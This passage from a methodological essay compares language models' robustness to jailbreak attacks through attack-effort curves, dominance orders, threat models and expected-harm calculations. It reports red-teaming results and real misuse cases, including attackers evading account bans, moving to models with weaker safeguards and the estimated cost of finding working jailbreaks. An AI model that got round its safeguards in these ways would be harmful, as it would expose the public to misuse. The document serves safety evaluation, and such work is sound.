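The squared ratio is 1/5 for X over Y and 1/5 for Y over Z, but 1/3 for X over Z. With a cut-off of 0.2, X ranks above Y and Y above Z, but X does not rank above Z, so the results are not a partial order. The unsquared ratio is 1/3 for all three pairs, so any cut-off gives the same result for all three.

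### From training runs to language models

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart applied the squared ratio to neural networks in 2019. Training the same network twice gives different results because training is partly random, so a method has a distribution of scores. In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) retell the 2019 example, which compares two training procedures, Adam and RMSprop, on labelling words by part of speech. Over thousands of runs, Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%) and RMSprop the higher median (93.5% against 93.2%). The two distributions must therefore cross, by the same argument used to find crossings among the forty open-weight models.

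Ulmer and colleagues turned the method into a software package and tested it on simulated scores. They recommend a cut-off of 0.2 because it kept the rates of both false alarms and missed differences acceptably low. Those rates concern sampling error. The simulations did not address which attackers an analyst may ignore, so they don't justify using 0.2 for that purpose when testing attack effort. For large language models, which cost too much to train repeatedly, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) suggests collecting extra scores by varying how the model generates its answers.

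Nitsure and colleagues extended the squared ratio to second-order dominance by applying it to running totals of the quantiles. They also found it hard to choose one cut-off that would rank many models consistently, and so proposed a *relative* ranking without any cut-off. It takes each model's average violation ratio against all the others and puts the model with the lowest average first. (They then test the pairwise differences and combine the wins into one list.)

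They ranked twelve models on following instructions. The relative second-order ranking agreed fairly well with one based on ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers. Flan-T5 came close to last under almost every method, but sixth by mean win rate. That common leaderboard score measures how often a model beats others but not how badly it fails.

They also ranked five open models on toxicity, using about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, with ten completions each. MPT-30B came first and the largest Llama 2 last. Falcon-40B moved from fourth to second when the toxicity score covered the prompt as well as the completion. The first- and second-order rankings were the same. A follow-up paper, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), compared models on several measures at once without first merging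 them into one score.

These comparisons all concern accuracy or answer quality, and none ranks attack-effort curves. The relative ranking would have two drawbacks if applied to such curves. With only two models, it amounts to a cut-off of one half, as Nitsure and colleagues note, so it almost never leaves a pair unranked. With more models, the order of two can depend on a third. At a horizon of 8, the relative first-order ranking puts A above B, with ratios of 0.47 and 0.53. If a copy of B that is very slightly worse at every budget is added, B dominates it, and B's average ratio falls to about 0.27 while A's stays near 0.47. B then ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting a weakened duplicate.

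### Naming the budgets to ignore

Atkinson's rule relaxes dominance in another way, by requiring agreement only over a chosen range of poverty lines. In 1988 James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks set out the general connection between such poverty comparisons and dominance of both orders.

For attacks, the analyst checks first-order dominance only over budgets from L to H, and so must specify both the smallest relevant budget, L, and the largest, H. Among the image classifiers, dropping the smallest alteration ranks robust-loss training above the other four and leaves only adversarial training and universal margin unranked against each other.

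A violation ratio allows exceptions at any budget if they are small in total, whereas a restricted range allows exceptions of any size, but only at budgets the analyst has named. For example, with the invented models C and D and a horizon of 1,000 attempts, C's violation ratio over D is 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.1 ranks C as safer. But the attack has a higher success rate on C at every budget from 3 to 109 attempts. At 22 attempts, it has broken 49.5% of requests on C and 38.0% on D. The ratio is small only because the remaining budgets, from 110 to 1,000, take up most of the range.

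To reach the same verdict with a restricted range, the analyst would have to set L to at least 110 and so declare that attackers with fewer attempts do not matter. Few would agree with that, and any reader could object. With a cut-off of 0.1, the analyst ignores those attackers without saying so.

A small violation inside a restricted range still blocks a ranking, so an analyst can combine the two methods by excluding some budgets for a stated reason and then tolerating a small violation among the rest. Reporting both where the violation falls and its size would have exposed the problem with C and D.

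Unlike dominance, the ratio also depends on the scale of the budget axis. At a horizon of 100 attempts, B's violation ratio over A is 0.005 if every attempt counts equally. It is about 0.10 if every doubling of the budget counts equally, because the first five attempts then take up far more of the axis. The curves are the same in both cases, but with a cut-off of 0.05, B ranks above A on the first scale and the pair is unranked on the second.

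## Ranking by the attackers a model will face

The cut-off for a small violation and the scale of the budget axis both determine how much weight each budget gets, and an analyst can choose either without considering who will attack. Another approach treats robustness as relative to particular attackers. The analyst starts with a *threat model*, a description of who will attack, what they want and what resources they have, and uses it to decide which part of the attack-effort curve matters.

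### One fixed budget

The simplest threat model has one kind of attacker with one budget. The analyst reads both curves at that budget and ranks the model with the lower attack success rate first. This puts A ahead of B at five attempts and behind it at six.

A fixed budget is easiest to justify when something outside the test enforces it. If a service suspends an account after 20 refused requests and new accounts are hard to get, the success rate after 100 attempts doesn't describe a realistic attacker. Even without a fixed limit, persistence can be risky for the attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that discounts attacks needing more calls, because each call gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attack and intervene.

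Suppose an attacker never gives up voluntarily, but the provider cuts the attacker off with probability d after each failed attempt. The budget is then exactly b attempts with probability d · (1 − d)^(b−1). Averaging the curves of A and B over these budgets gives the attacker's chance of success:

| Chance of a cut-off after each failure | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 29% | 19% | 14% |
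| Model B | 23% | 19% | 16% |

B is safer than A if the detection rate is below about 20%, and A is safer above that. A provider can estimate its own detection rate, so it doesn't have to guess at this threat model.

A common threshold also makes results from different laboratories comparable, and it suits a minimum standard particularly well. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a standard for the research organisation FAR.AI. It acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly how robust a model should be, since attackers vary and look for the weakest link. It is simpler to set a minimum, which is that defences already in wide use should stop attacks that are cheap and easy to find. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target model, which are often more expensive, so meeting it does not prove that a model is secure. A model that fails it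 is vulnerable to at least one cheap attack.

In July 2026 they estimated the cost of finding a method that succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area of misuse. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound for those two. Crossing curves don't undermine a standard of this kind, because it does not rank the models that pass.

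Crossing curves are an objection to ranking models at one threshold when the researcher gives no reason for choosing it. Of the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues counted, 12 used a single threshold, five used a few and five examined a wide range. The usual thresholds for CIFAR-10 photographs were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and the researchers knew of no published reasons for such choices. A standard threshold can also distort training. For two sets of pictures, the robustness curve changed slope at about the alteration size that the classifier had been trained to resist. Training may have made the classifier resist alterations up to that size without making it much more robust to larger ones. Risse and colleagues conceded that researchers need some way to tell small alterations from large ones, especially when curves cross.

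### Expected harm

A fuller threat model allows for attackers with different budgets and different aims. Let n be the number of attackers and h(b) the average harm that an attacker with budget b does after succeeding, with w(b) again the share of attackers who have that budget. If each attacker makes one request, of the same kinds as in the test, then

expected harm = n · [ F(1)·w(1)·h(1) + F(2)·w(2)·h(2) + … + F(H)·w(H)·h(H) ]

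If every success does the same harm, this ranks models by the expected success V(w) used for dominance. Otherwise, a budget counts for more when the attackers who have it do more damage. The number n cancels out when the same attackers face both models, but it affects whether either model is safe enough to release.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, apply the same reasoning to companies that use classifiers. A robust classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it is the worse choice when attacks are rare. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier works and that attacks on the robust one have no effect. If all errors cost the same, the robust classifier is worth having only if

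loss of accuracy < share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the ordinary classifier

If ordinary accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the requirement falls to about 86.3% under their equation. They point out that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not money a fraudster has moved abroad.

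Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust classifiers. In the version published in 2025, they also call for benchmark threat models closer to real use.

### The parts of a misuse safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer collects these inputs:

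| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year (a), damage per success (D), and how long attackers persist | Survey of experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time, with no AI assistant | Survey of experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time, with an unprotected assistant; harmful requests per day (Q) | Experts' estimates, based on tests of the assistant's capabilities |
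| Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, E(r) | Effort curves from paid testers who try to evade the safeguards |

The calculation first turns the testers' effort into delay. With an unprotected assistant, an attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and p_post is the chance with the protected one. Suppose an attacker who makes three requests a day to the unprotected assistant would have a 20% chance of success after 30 days. If getting the same 90 requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches 20% only on day 90.

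The developer then averages this delayed curve over the time that attackers are willing to spend, which has density f(t):

risk = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) · f(t) dt

Subtracting the risk that would exist without an assistant leaves the risk due to the assistant. (The printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains p_pre, apparently by mistake.) In the notation above, p_post corresponds to F, f to w and D to h, except that D is the same for every attacker.

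The safety case assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, so shorter efforts do not count. Under that threat model, A's lead over B in the first five attempts would be irrelevant if five attempts take an afternoon. The safety case also treats an account ban as a delay, not the end of an attack. Testers are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score based on how long a separate team needs to get around a ban.

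None of the inputs comes from a real deployment, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest handling the uncertainty with conservative estimates, which overstate the risk. This makes sense for checking whether one model's risk is below a limit. It does not help to rank two models whose curves cross, because overstating the share of persistent attackers favours B and understating it favours A.

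### The break-even share for models A and B

Suppose there are only two kinds of attacker. Casual attackers make one attempt and persistent attackers make up to 100. If a share q of attackers is persistent and all successes do equal harm, the expected success rates are

- model A: 5.0% · (1 − q) + 84.0% · q
- model B: 10.0% · (1 − q) + 41.0% · q

A has a 5.0-point advantage against casual attackers, and B has a 43.1-point advantage against persistent ones. The models tie when the share of persistent attackers, q, is 5.0 / (5.0 + 43.1), or about 10.4%. A is safer below that share, and B is safer above it.

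If a persistent attacker's success does m times as much harm as a casual attacker's, the break-even share becomes 5.0 / (5.0 + 43.1 · m):

| Harm of a persistent attacker's success, relative to a casual one's | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even share of persistent attackers | 10.4% | 1.1% | 0.12% | 0.012% |

With equal harm, the break-even share stays between 9% and 13% if the persistent attackers make anywhere from 50 to 10,000 attempts. It is 37% if they stop after ten. An analyst who is confident that they make at least 50 attempts does not need a more exact estimate of the number.

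The break-even share of persistent attackers varies widely between pairs of models. Feng and colleagues measured a crossing between GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B under text augmentation with the HarmBench judge. If attackers make either one attempt or a thousand and all successes do equal harm, Llama is safer as long as fewer than about 65% of attackers make a thousand. The threshold is this high because Llama's advantage at one attempt (9.3 points) is almost twice as large as its disadvantage at a thousand (5.0 points).

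The definition of success can matter even more than the mix of attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) were concerned with non-experts who need detailed, reliable answers to most of a long series of questions. They invited 405 people to try to get ten forbidden answers from a protected model, for a reward of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unprotected model's.

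Suppose an attacker needs answers to at least eight of ten randomly drawn questions. With 100 attempts at each question, the attacker succeeds about 79% of the time against A and 1.5% against B. With one attempt at each, success is practically impossible against either model, so A's better record on single requests does almost nothing to prevent this kind of harm. B is therefore safer unless fewer than one attacker in two million is persistent.

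### What is known about real attackers' budgets

One objection to weighting by attackers is that nobody knows the weights. Recent evidence gives a rough idea of how hard real attackers try, but it does not include a count of their attempts per request.

Many attackers seem to make little effort. In a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, *WildChat* (2024) found that many of the prompts people used to get around refusals were exact copies of prompts circulating online. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared toxic and ordinary conversations from a pool of 2.2 million on measures such as length, variety of words and readability. Nearly all the differences were negligible, and no measure had the long tail that a few extremely elaborate attacks would produce. But a simple prompt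 can come after hundreds of failed attempts, and the study identified attacks by automatic toxicity scores, which also pick up people who are merely rude. Creo and colleagues caution that more advanced actors could go beyond the limits they observed.

Criminals do not necessarily try harder. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026), from Cisco's security group Talos, examined prompt logs from attackers' own computers and found no sophisticated tricks. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers mostly used closed models, whose providers can limit attempts and ban accounts.

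At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an organisation that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the organisation then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. It wanted to copy the model's abilities rather than get a harmful answer, but its test requests alone were 120 times the budget of the persistent attackers in the worked example. Bans did not stop such operators for long. One regained access within days, and another moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000. Counting a ban as a delay, as Clymer and colleagues do, fits these cases better than treating it as the end of the budget. Anthropic notes that these cases are not typical misuse, so they don't show how common such large budgets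 are.

The relation between effort and harm is also uncertain. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The risk score was only weakly correlated (0.27) with the number of techniques an attacker used. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many techniques as the most dangerous one, who was behind an espionage campaign. The number of techniques is not the same as the number of attempts, but the weak correlation is a reason not to assume that h(b) rises steadily with b. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of a year, though better detection may explain part of the increase. These shares do not describe attackers in general, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

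A provider could estimate w(b) from its own logs, but counting attempts would underestimate some attackers' budgets. An attacker who succeeds on the third attempt may have been willing to make 500. Success therefore censors the attacker's budget, just as the end of a test censors effort to first success. The Kaplan–Meier method can correct for this if attackers' budgets are unrelated to the difficulty of their requests. The logs will still understate budgets when one attacker uses several accounts or continues on another company's model.

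Attackers also copy each other's prompts. One person may spend weeks finding a method that others then use on their first attempt, so a few persistent attackers can raise F(1) for everyone. Clymer and colleagues address this by letting their testers search the internet for published methods and by repeating the evaluation after release. In a simulation with invented inputs, a method that defeated all the safeguards took about three months to push the risk over the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

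### Ranges in place of a forecast

The evidence does not show whether persistent attackers make up more or less than 10.4% of the total, the break-even share. An analyst can often rank the models from a rough estimate, because the ranking depends only on whether the true share is above or below break-even. If harms are equal and the persistent share is between 15% and 60%, B is safer across the whole range. A range of 5% to 20% leaves the models unranked because it includes the break-even share.

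Uncertainty about harm fits into the same comparison. B is safer whenever

(persistent attackers / casual attackers) · m > 0.116

An analyst might think that there is at least one persistent attacker for every 50 casual ones and that a persistent attacker's success does at least six times as much harm as a casual attacker's. Multiplying the attacker ratio by the harm ratio then gives at least 0.12, which is enough to rank B first without a best guess for either number. An analyst who allows a wider range of attacker distributions can rank fewer pairs of models, and one who allows every distribution can rank only the pairs that first-order dominance ranks.

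Ranges are less helpful when the worst harm would come from a few well-funded attackers, because m might then be anywhere from ten to a million and the relevant budgets may lie beyond the tested range. In the worked example, a large m at least gives a clear answer, since the break-even share at m = 1,000 is about one attacker in 8,600. But if the curves cross again at untested budgets, a large m multiplies an unknown difference. Reporting expected harm separately for casual and well-funded attackers is more informative than reporting only the total.

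### Attackers who respond to the model

So far the attackers' budgets have not depended on the model, but real attackers may keep going only while success seems likely enough. Suppose they know the curves and stop once the next attempt has less than a 1% chance of working. They make up to 81 attempts on A and succeed 81% of the time, but stop after ten on B and succeed 26% of the time. B's lead is larger than when everyone makes 100 attempts (84% against 41%), because attackers soon give up on B's remaining requests. If they instead stop below a 5% chance, they make one attempt on A and two on B, and succeed 5% and 14.5% of the time, which puts A ahead. The analyst can still compare the models, but has to do so across a range of stopping rules instead of a range of budgets.

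Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail with one model could "shop around" for another, and Anthropic has seen this happen. One company gave up on Claude Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another developer's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A separate service sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse.

If A and B are both available and attackers know the curves, casual attackers will choose B and persistent ones will choose A, because those are the models on which they succeed more often. Casual attackers then succeed 10% of the time and persistent ones 84%, whichever model the analyst ranks first. The ranking still matters for deciding which model to withdraw. Withdrawing A lowers the persistent attackers' success rate to 41%, and withdrawing B lowers the casual attackers' rate to 5%. If successful attacks by either group do equal harm, the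 two withdrawals prevent the same amount of harm when 10.4% of attackers are persistent, the same break-even share as before. But if a third model with hardly any safeguards is available, withdrawing either A or B protects only against attackers who cannot or will not use the third.

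## Whether two models share a scale of effort

All the comparisons so far treat one attempt on model A as equal to one attempt on model B. Researchers disagree about whether attempts are the right unit, and changing the unit can change which model ranks first.

### Operations, calls, hours or money

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure every attack in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs to run a model. One pass through a language model takes roughly 2 · N · L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens (pieces of words). They use this measure mainly because steps of different attacks are hardly comparable. One step of the gradient-based attack they tested tries 128 candidate texts and also computes a gradient, so it takes about 131 times as many operations as one pass over the same text. If they counted steps instead,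 that step would count the same as sending one prepared template.

They also prefer counting operations to measuring running time, which can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware and software. Energy, time and money are each the number of operations multiplied by some factor, so they expect rankings by operations to carry over to these measures. The rankings carry over only if the factor is the same for both models.

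He and colleagues object that a total in operations adds up resources an attacker cannot freely exchange. Someone with a large computer cannot send unlimited messages to a commercial model, because providers set quotas, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. They therefore count calls to the target model, including those that end in a refusal or a blocked answer. They separately count *attacker calls*, which go to the language model that writes the attacker's prompts. They concede that neither count covers the length of the texts, the provider's prices or the human work of writing templates.

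Clymer and colleagues measured effort in time because their safety case converts testers' effort into days of delay. Timm and colleagues used dollars. Hours and dollars can include skilled labour, which the other units leave out, but hours depend on who the testers are, and dollar costs change whenever a provider changes its prices.

The best unit is probably whichever resource the attacker runs out of first. For a model anyone can download, this may be computation, since attackers run it on their own machines. For a closed model, it is more likely to be calls or money, because the provider runs the model.

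### What each ranking needs from the scale

First-order dominance needs very little. If φ is any increasing function, then T ≤ b exactly when φ(T) ≤ φ(b). Replacing attempts with their logarithm, or with a price that is the same for both models, relabels the budgets but leaves every pair of success rates as it was. The other rankings need more:

| Ranking | Changes of scale that keep every verdict, if applied to both models |
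|---|---|
| First-order dominance | any increasing function |
| Success rate at one budget, budget to a threshold | any increasing function, if it also converts the budget |
| Second-order dominance | multiplication by a constant; logarithms and other concave functions |
| Mirror order | multiplication by a constant; squares and other convex functions |
| Restricted mean effort, areas, violation ratio | multiplication by a constant |

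Lando, Arab and Oliveira (2020) prove the result for second-order dominance as a lemma in *Second-order stochastic comparisons of order statistics*. The proof is that an increasing concave function of an increasing concave function is also increasing and concave. The converse of the lemma does not hold, so taking logarithms preserves every second-order ranking but can add new ones, which may disappear when the analyst converts back to attempts.

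Model A dominates model B to second order up to a horizon of 8 when effort is counted in attempts, and up to a horizon of 14 on a logarithmic scale. Dominance extends further on the logarithmic scale because it requires agreement only among a narrower class of evaluators, roughly those who think that each doubling of the budget contains no more attackers than the doubling before.

A change of scale can more easily reverse a ranking based on averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, examined surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. When the underlying distributions of two groups cross, some increasing rescaling of happiness reverses the order of their averages. For A and B, taking logarithms of effort reverses the order. With a horizon of 13 attempts, the restricted mean effort is 10.1 for A and 10.4 for B, so B looks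 safer. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 8.5 for A and 8.3 for B, so A looks safer. Attack effort has several natural units, whereas happiness has none, so an analyst who ranks models by an average can at least give a reason for the unit.

The choice of statistical test also depends on these properties. *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (Baringhaus and Grübel, 2009) studies the order called the mirror order here. Multiplication by a constant is the only rescaling that leaves this order entirely unchanged. A test that uses only the ranks of the observations gives the same result on every scale, so it cannot be right for an order that depends on the scale. The paper gives an example in which the mirror order holds but the Wilcoxon test, a common rank test, would almost certainly reject it in a large sample.

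### When an attempt costs more on one model

Even first-order dominance requires attempts to convert to effort in the same way for both models, but an attempt often takes more effort on one model than on another. He et al. let reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generate up to 3,072 tokens per call and other models up to 1,024, so a call to a reasoning model can produce three times as much text.

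Suppose an attempt costs three units on model A and one unit on model B. With 30 units, an attacker can make ten attempts on A or 30 on B:

| Units available per request | 3 | 15 | 29 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 34.5% | 63.5% |
| Model B | 17.4% | 28.8% | 33.3% | 33.5% | 41.0% |

The crossing moves from 6 attempts to 30 units. If an attempt on A takes eight units, the curves do not cross until 112 units, so A dominates B to first order at every budget up to 100. If an attempt instead takes three units on B and one on A, B dominates A to first order at every budget. In all these cases the models refuse exactly as often as before, and only the number of units per attempt differs.

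If one model dominates another when effort is counted in attempts, and each attempt on it costs at least as much, then it also dominates when effort is counted in cost, because the same budget buys no more attempts on it than on its rival. If attempts on the dominant model cost less, the ranking needs to be checked.

Attack steps take more computation on larger models, which accounts for much of what Ehghaghi and colleagues found about model size. Under the gradient-based attack, the average computation needed to break half the requests rose from 20.0 trillion operations on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 399.7 trillion on one about 15 times as large. Each step takes almost 15 times as much computation on the larger model, so the number of steps rose only about 1.3-fold. The larger model did resist better, since the attack's success rate after ten steps was 73% instead of 99%, but the 20-fold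 rise in computation greatly overstates how much better it resists each step. An attacker who has to pay for the computation may still care about the 20-fold figure.

Whose computation to include is also debatable. Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula adds the judge's computation to each attempt, although an attacker could read the answer instead. Adding the same amount for every model narrows the relative difference in computation between large and small models. The totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues published do not always seem to follow the formula. With the text lengths they report, one judgement would take about 30 trillion operations, but they give a total of only 8.2 trillion for breaking half the requests on the smallest Qwen2.5 model with templates.

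### Curves drawn against average spending

Risk-compute curves look like attack-effort curves, but their horizontal axis, the average computation already spent per request, is not a budget that any single request has to stay within. If every attempt costs one unit and the attacker allows λ attempts per request, the curve plots F(λ) against the restricted mean effort at horizon λ:

E[ min(T, λ) ]

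Suppose that every request on a "uniform" model breaks at attempt 9. On an "uneven" model, half the requests break at attempt 1 and half at attempt 10.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model: success rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform model: average attempts used | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Uneven model: success rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Uneven model: average attempts used | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |

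The two models' true attack-effort curves cross. An attacker who makes up to nine attempts per request succeeds on every request against the uniform model but on only half against the uneven one. Plotting success rate against the average number of attempts hides this. On that plot, the uneven model reaches 50% at 1 attempt and 100% at 5.5, while the uniform model stays at zero until 9. The uniform model seems safer against every attacker because its curve is never the higher one.

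Reliability engineers call this average the *total time on test*. *Bootstrap-based tests for the total time on test and the excess wealth* (Lando and Legramanti, 2023) describes the order that results from comparing it at every success rate. First-order dominance implies this order, which in turn implies second-order dominance. Therefore, even if two average-effort curves do not cross, there may be no first-order dominance between the models.

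A crossing between average-cost curves is more informative. If every attempt on a given model costs about the same, first-order dominance in computation would prevent such a crossing, so the crossing between Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version under the attack PAIR shows that neither dominates the other to first order in computation. Under the template attack, the curve for the safety-trained model was lower throughout, but this does not establish first-order dominance.

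Average-cost curves do suit an attacker who has many requests, pays for them all from one fund and cares only about the total bill. To study attackers who have a limit on each request, a tester needs the following data for every request and every run:

- the cost of each attempt, and whether it succeeded;
- the total cost at the first success, or at the point where the tester stopped if no attempt succeeded.

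The tester can then plot the share of requests broken within each amount of effort. Because ten attempts take more effort on some requests than on others, unbroken requests are censored at different totals. Simple counting works up to the smallest of these totals. Beyond that, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which assumes that the total at which testing stopped is unrelated to how hard the request was to break. Short refusals could violate this assumption, because ten attempts would then take the least effort on the requests that are hardest to break. The program that Ehghaghi and colleagues used records every attempt, so redrawing their curves this way should not require new attacks.

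### Several resources at once

An analyst who does not want to convert everything into one unit can give the attacker a separate limit for each resource. With T₁ target calls and T₂ attacker calls used by the first success, the curve becomes a surface:

F(b₁, b₂) = P( T₁ ≤ b₁ and T₂ ≤ b₂ )

One model dominates another if its success rate is no higher for any pair of limits and is lower for some pair. Separate curves for the two resources are not enough to check this. Take two more invented models, M and N:

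| | Half of the requests | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1 target call, 10 attacker calls | 10 target calls, 1 attacker call |
| Model N | 1 target call, 1 attacker call | 10 target calls, 10 attacker calls |

The two models have identical curves for either resource alone. But an attacker limited to five calls of each kind succeeds on half the requests against N and none against M. The attack success rate is never higher on M than on N, so M dominates N.

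Suppose that every call costs a dollar and the attacker has a single budget in dollars. Each request on M costs $11, while those on N cost $2 or $20. An attacker with $11 per request breaks everything on M and half the requests on N, so M no longer dominates. The dispute between the two research groups therefore matters in practice. A common price is right if the attacker can exchange one resource for the other, and separate limits are right otherwise. Real attackers fall between these cases because they can buy extra accounts, but not instantly or without risk.

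He and colleagues compare attacks on two resources by looking for the *Pareto frontier*. An attack is on the frontier if no other attack uses as few or fewer calls of both kinds and strictly fewer of one. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, the attacks on the frontier depend on the success rate that the attacker wants. Each cell gives target calls, then attacker calls, and bold type marks the frontier:

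| Attack | 30% success | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | **3 / 2.3** | **13 / 7.1** | not reached |
| TAP | **2 / 7.4** | **8 / 16.6** | 89 / 58.5 |
| ReNeLLM | **1 / 17.5** | **1 / 17.5** | **4 / 30.3** |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3 / 3.5 | **11 / 7.5** | **82 / 20.0** |

Rainbow Teaming joins the frontier at 60%, and PAIR and TAP have left it by 90%, so a frontier at one threshold is as incomplete as a success rate at one budget. In each cell, the number of target calls is a limit on each request, but the number of attacker calls is an average over requests, so an attacker limited to 17.5 attacker calls on every request might not reach 60% with ReNeLLM. A comparison under separate limits on target and attacker calls would need both counts for each request.

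This frontier compares attacks on one model. The same method could compare models under one attack. For a developer, the better model would be the one on which the attack needs more, rather than fewer, calls of both kinds.

### When the order depends on the type of attack

Two models can also change places because the attack changes, and then no choice of unit restores a single order. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version under two other attacks as well as PAIR, allowing up to ten steps and repeating each test with ten random seeds. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, then on JailbreakBench:

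| Type of attack | Original model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% / 28% | 67% / 63% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 98% / 96% | 75% / 74% |
| Templates | 86% / 83% | 83% / 84% |

The extra training helped against PAIR, but it made the model much less robust to the gradient-based attack and had little effect on the final success rate of templates. The large differences appear on both sets of requests, though the sets overlap. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language. The gradient-based attack instead searches for strings of tokens that may look nothing like ordinary text.

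Which row matters depends on what the attacker can access. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download for these two models but not for a closed one. Even an attacker who can run all three attacks might ignore the gradient-based one. The most successful attack reaches 98% on the original model and 83% on the safety-trained one, but these worst-case figures cover only tested attacks.

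Other models keep their order across attacks. The same tests covered four training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. On HarmBench, the stages ranked in the same order by attack success rate under all three attacks. The first stage of safety training was the most robust, and the untrained base model was the least.

Commercial models show reversals too. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapts over several turns. The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 2.74% with single prompts and 24.68% in conversations. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the rate fell from about 34% to 7.89%, the lowest of the 15 in conversations. The gap between the two models in conversations is too large to be due to chance, even if each conversation, which averaged about five attacks, counts as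 one observation.

The two figures for Nova 2 Lite, one for a single turn and one for several, cannot be points on the same attack-effort curve, because such a curve cannot fall as the budget grows. Either the attacks or the requests must have differed, and Conley and Chang do not report using the same requests for both tests. They also chose prompts partly for their high success rates and relied on Cisco's own labels for what counted as a success. Their results are good evidence that a ranking based on single prompts may not hold for conversations, but they cannot show at what budget any two models' curves cross.

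## Whether a measured crossing is real

In a measured crossing, one model usually leads by a few percentage points at small budgets and the other leads by a few points at large ones. Chance, a judge's mistakes, or an attack that happens to suit one of the models can produce differences of that size. The same errors can make one model seem to dominate another when it does not.

### Chance and the choice of requests

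In He and colleagues' data, the crossing between the two sizes of Llama-3.1 depends on a small difference at 100 calls, where Best-of-N had broken 192 of 200 requests on the smaller model and 186 on the larger. If these were two separate samples of requests, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from −1.5 to 7.5 points.

Both models faced the same requests, however, so a *paired* comparison is better. A request that broke on both models, or on neither, gives no information about which is safer. Only the remaining requests count, and their number depends on an overlap that the two totals do not reveal:

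| Unbroken on both models | Broken only on the smaller | Broken only on the larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 0.29 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of these requests were equally likely to fall on either side. It is below the usual 5% only if all eight requests that survived on the smaller model also survived on the larger. The other half of the crossing depends on average calls, 27.4 against 23.0. This difference may also be due to chance, since its standard error for separate samples could be as high as 4.2 calls. The pair is best described as *undetermined*, meaning the data cannot show whether one model dominates or the curves cross.

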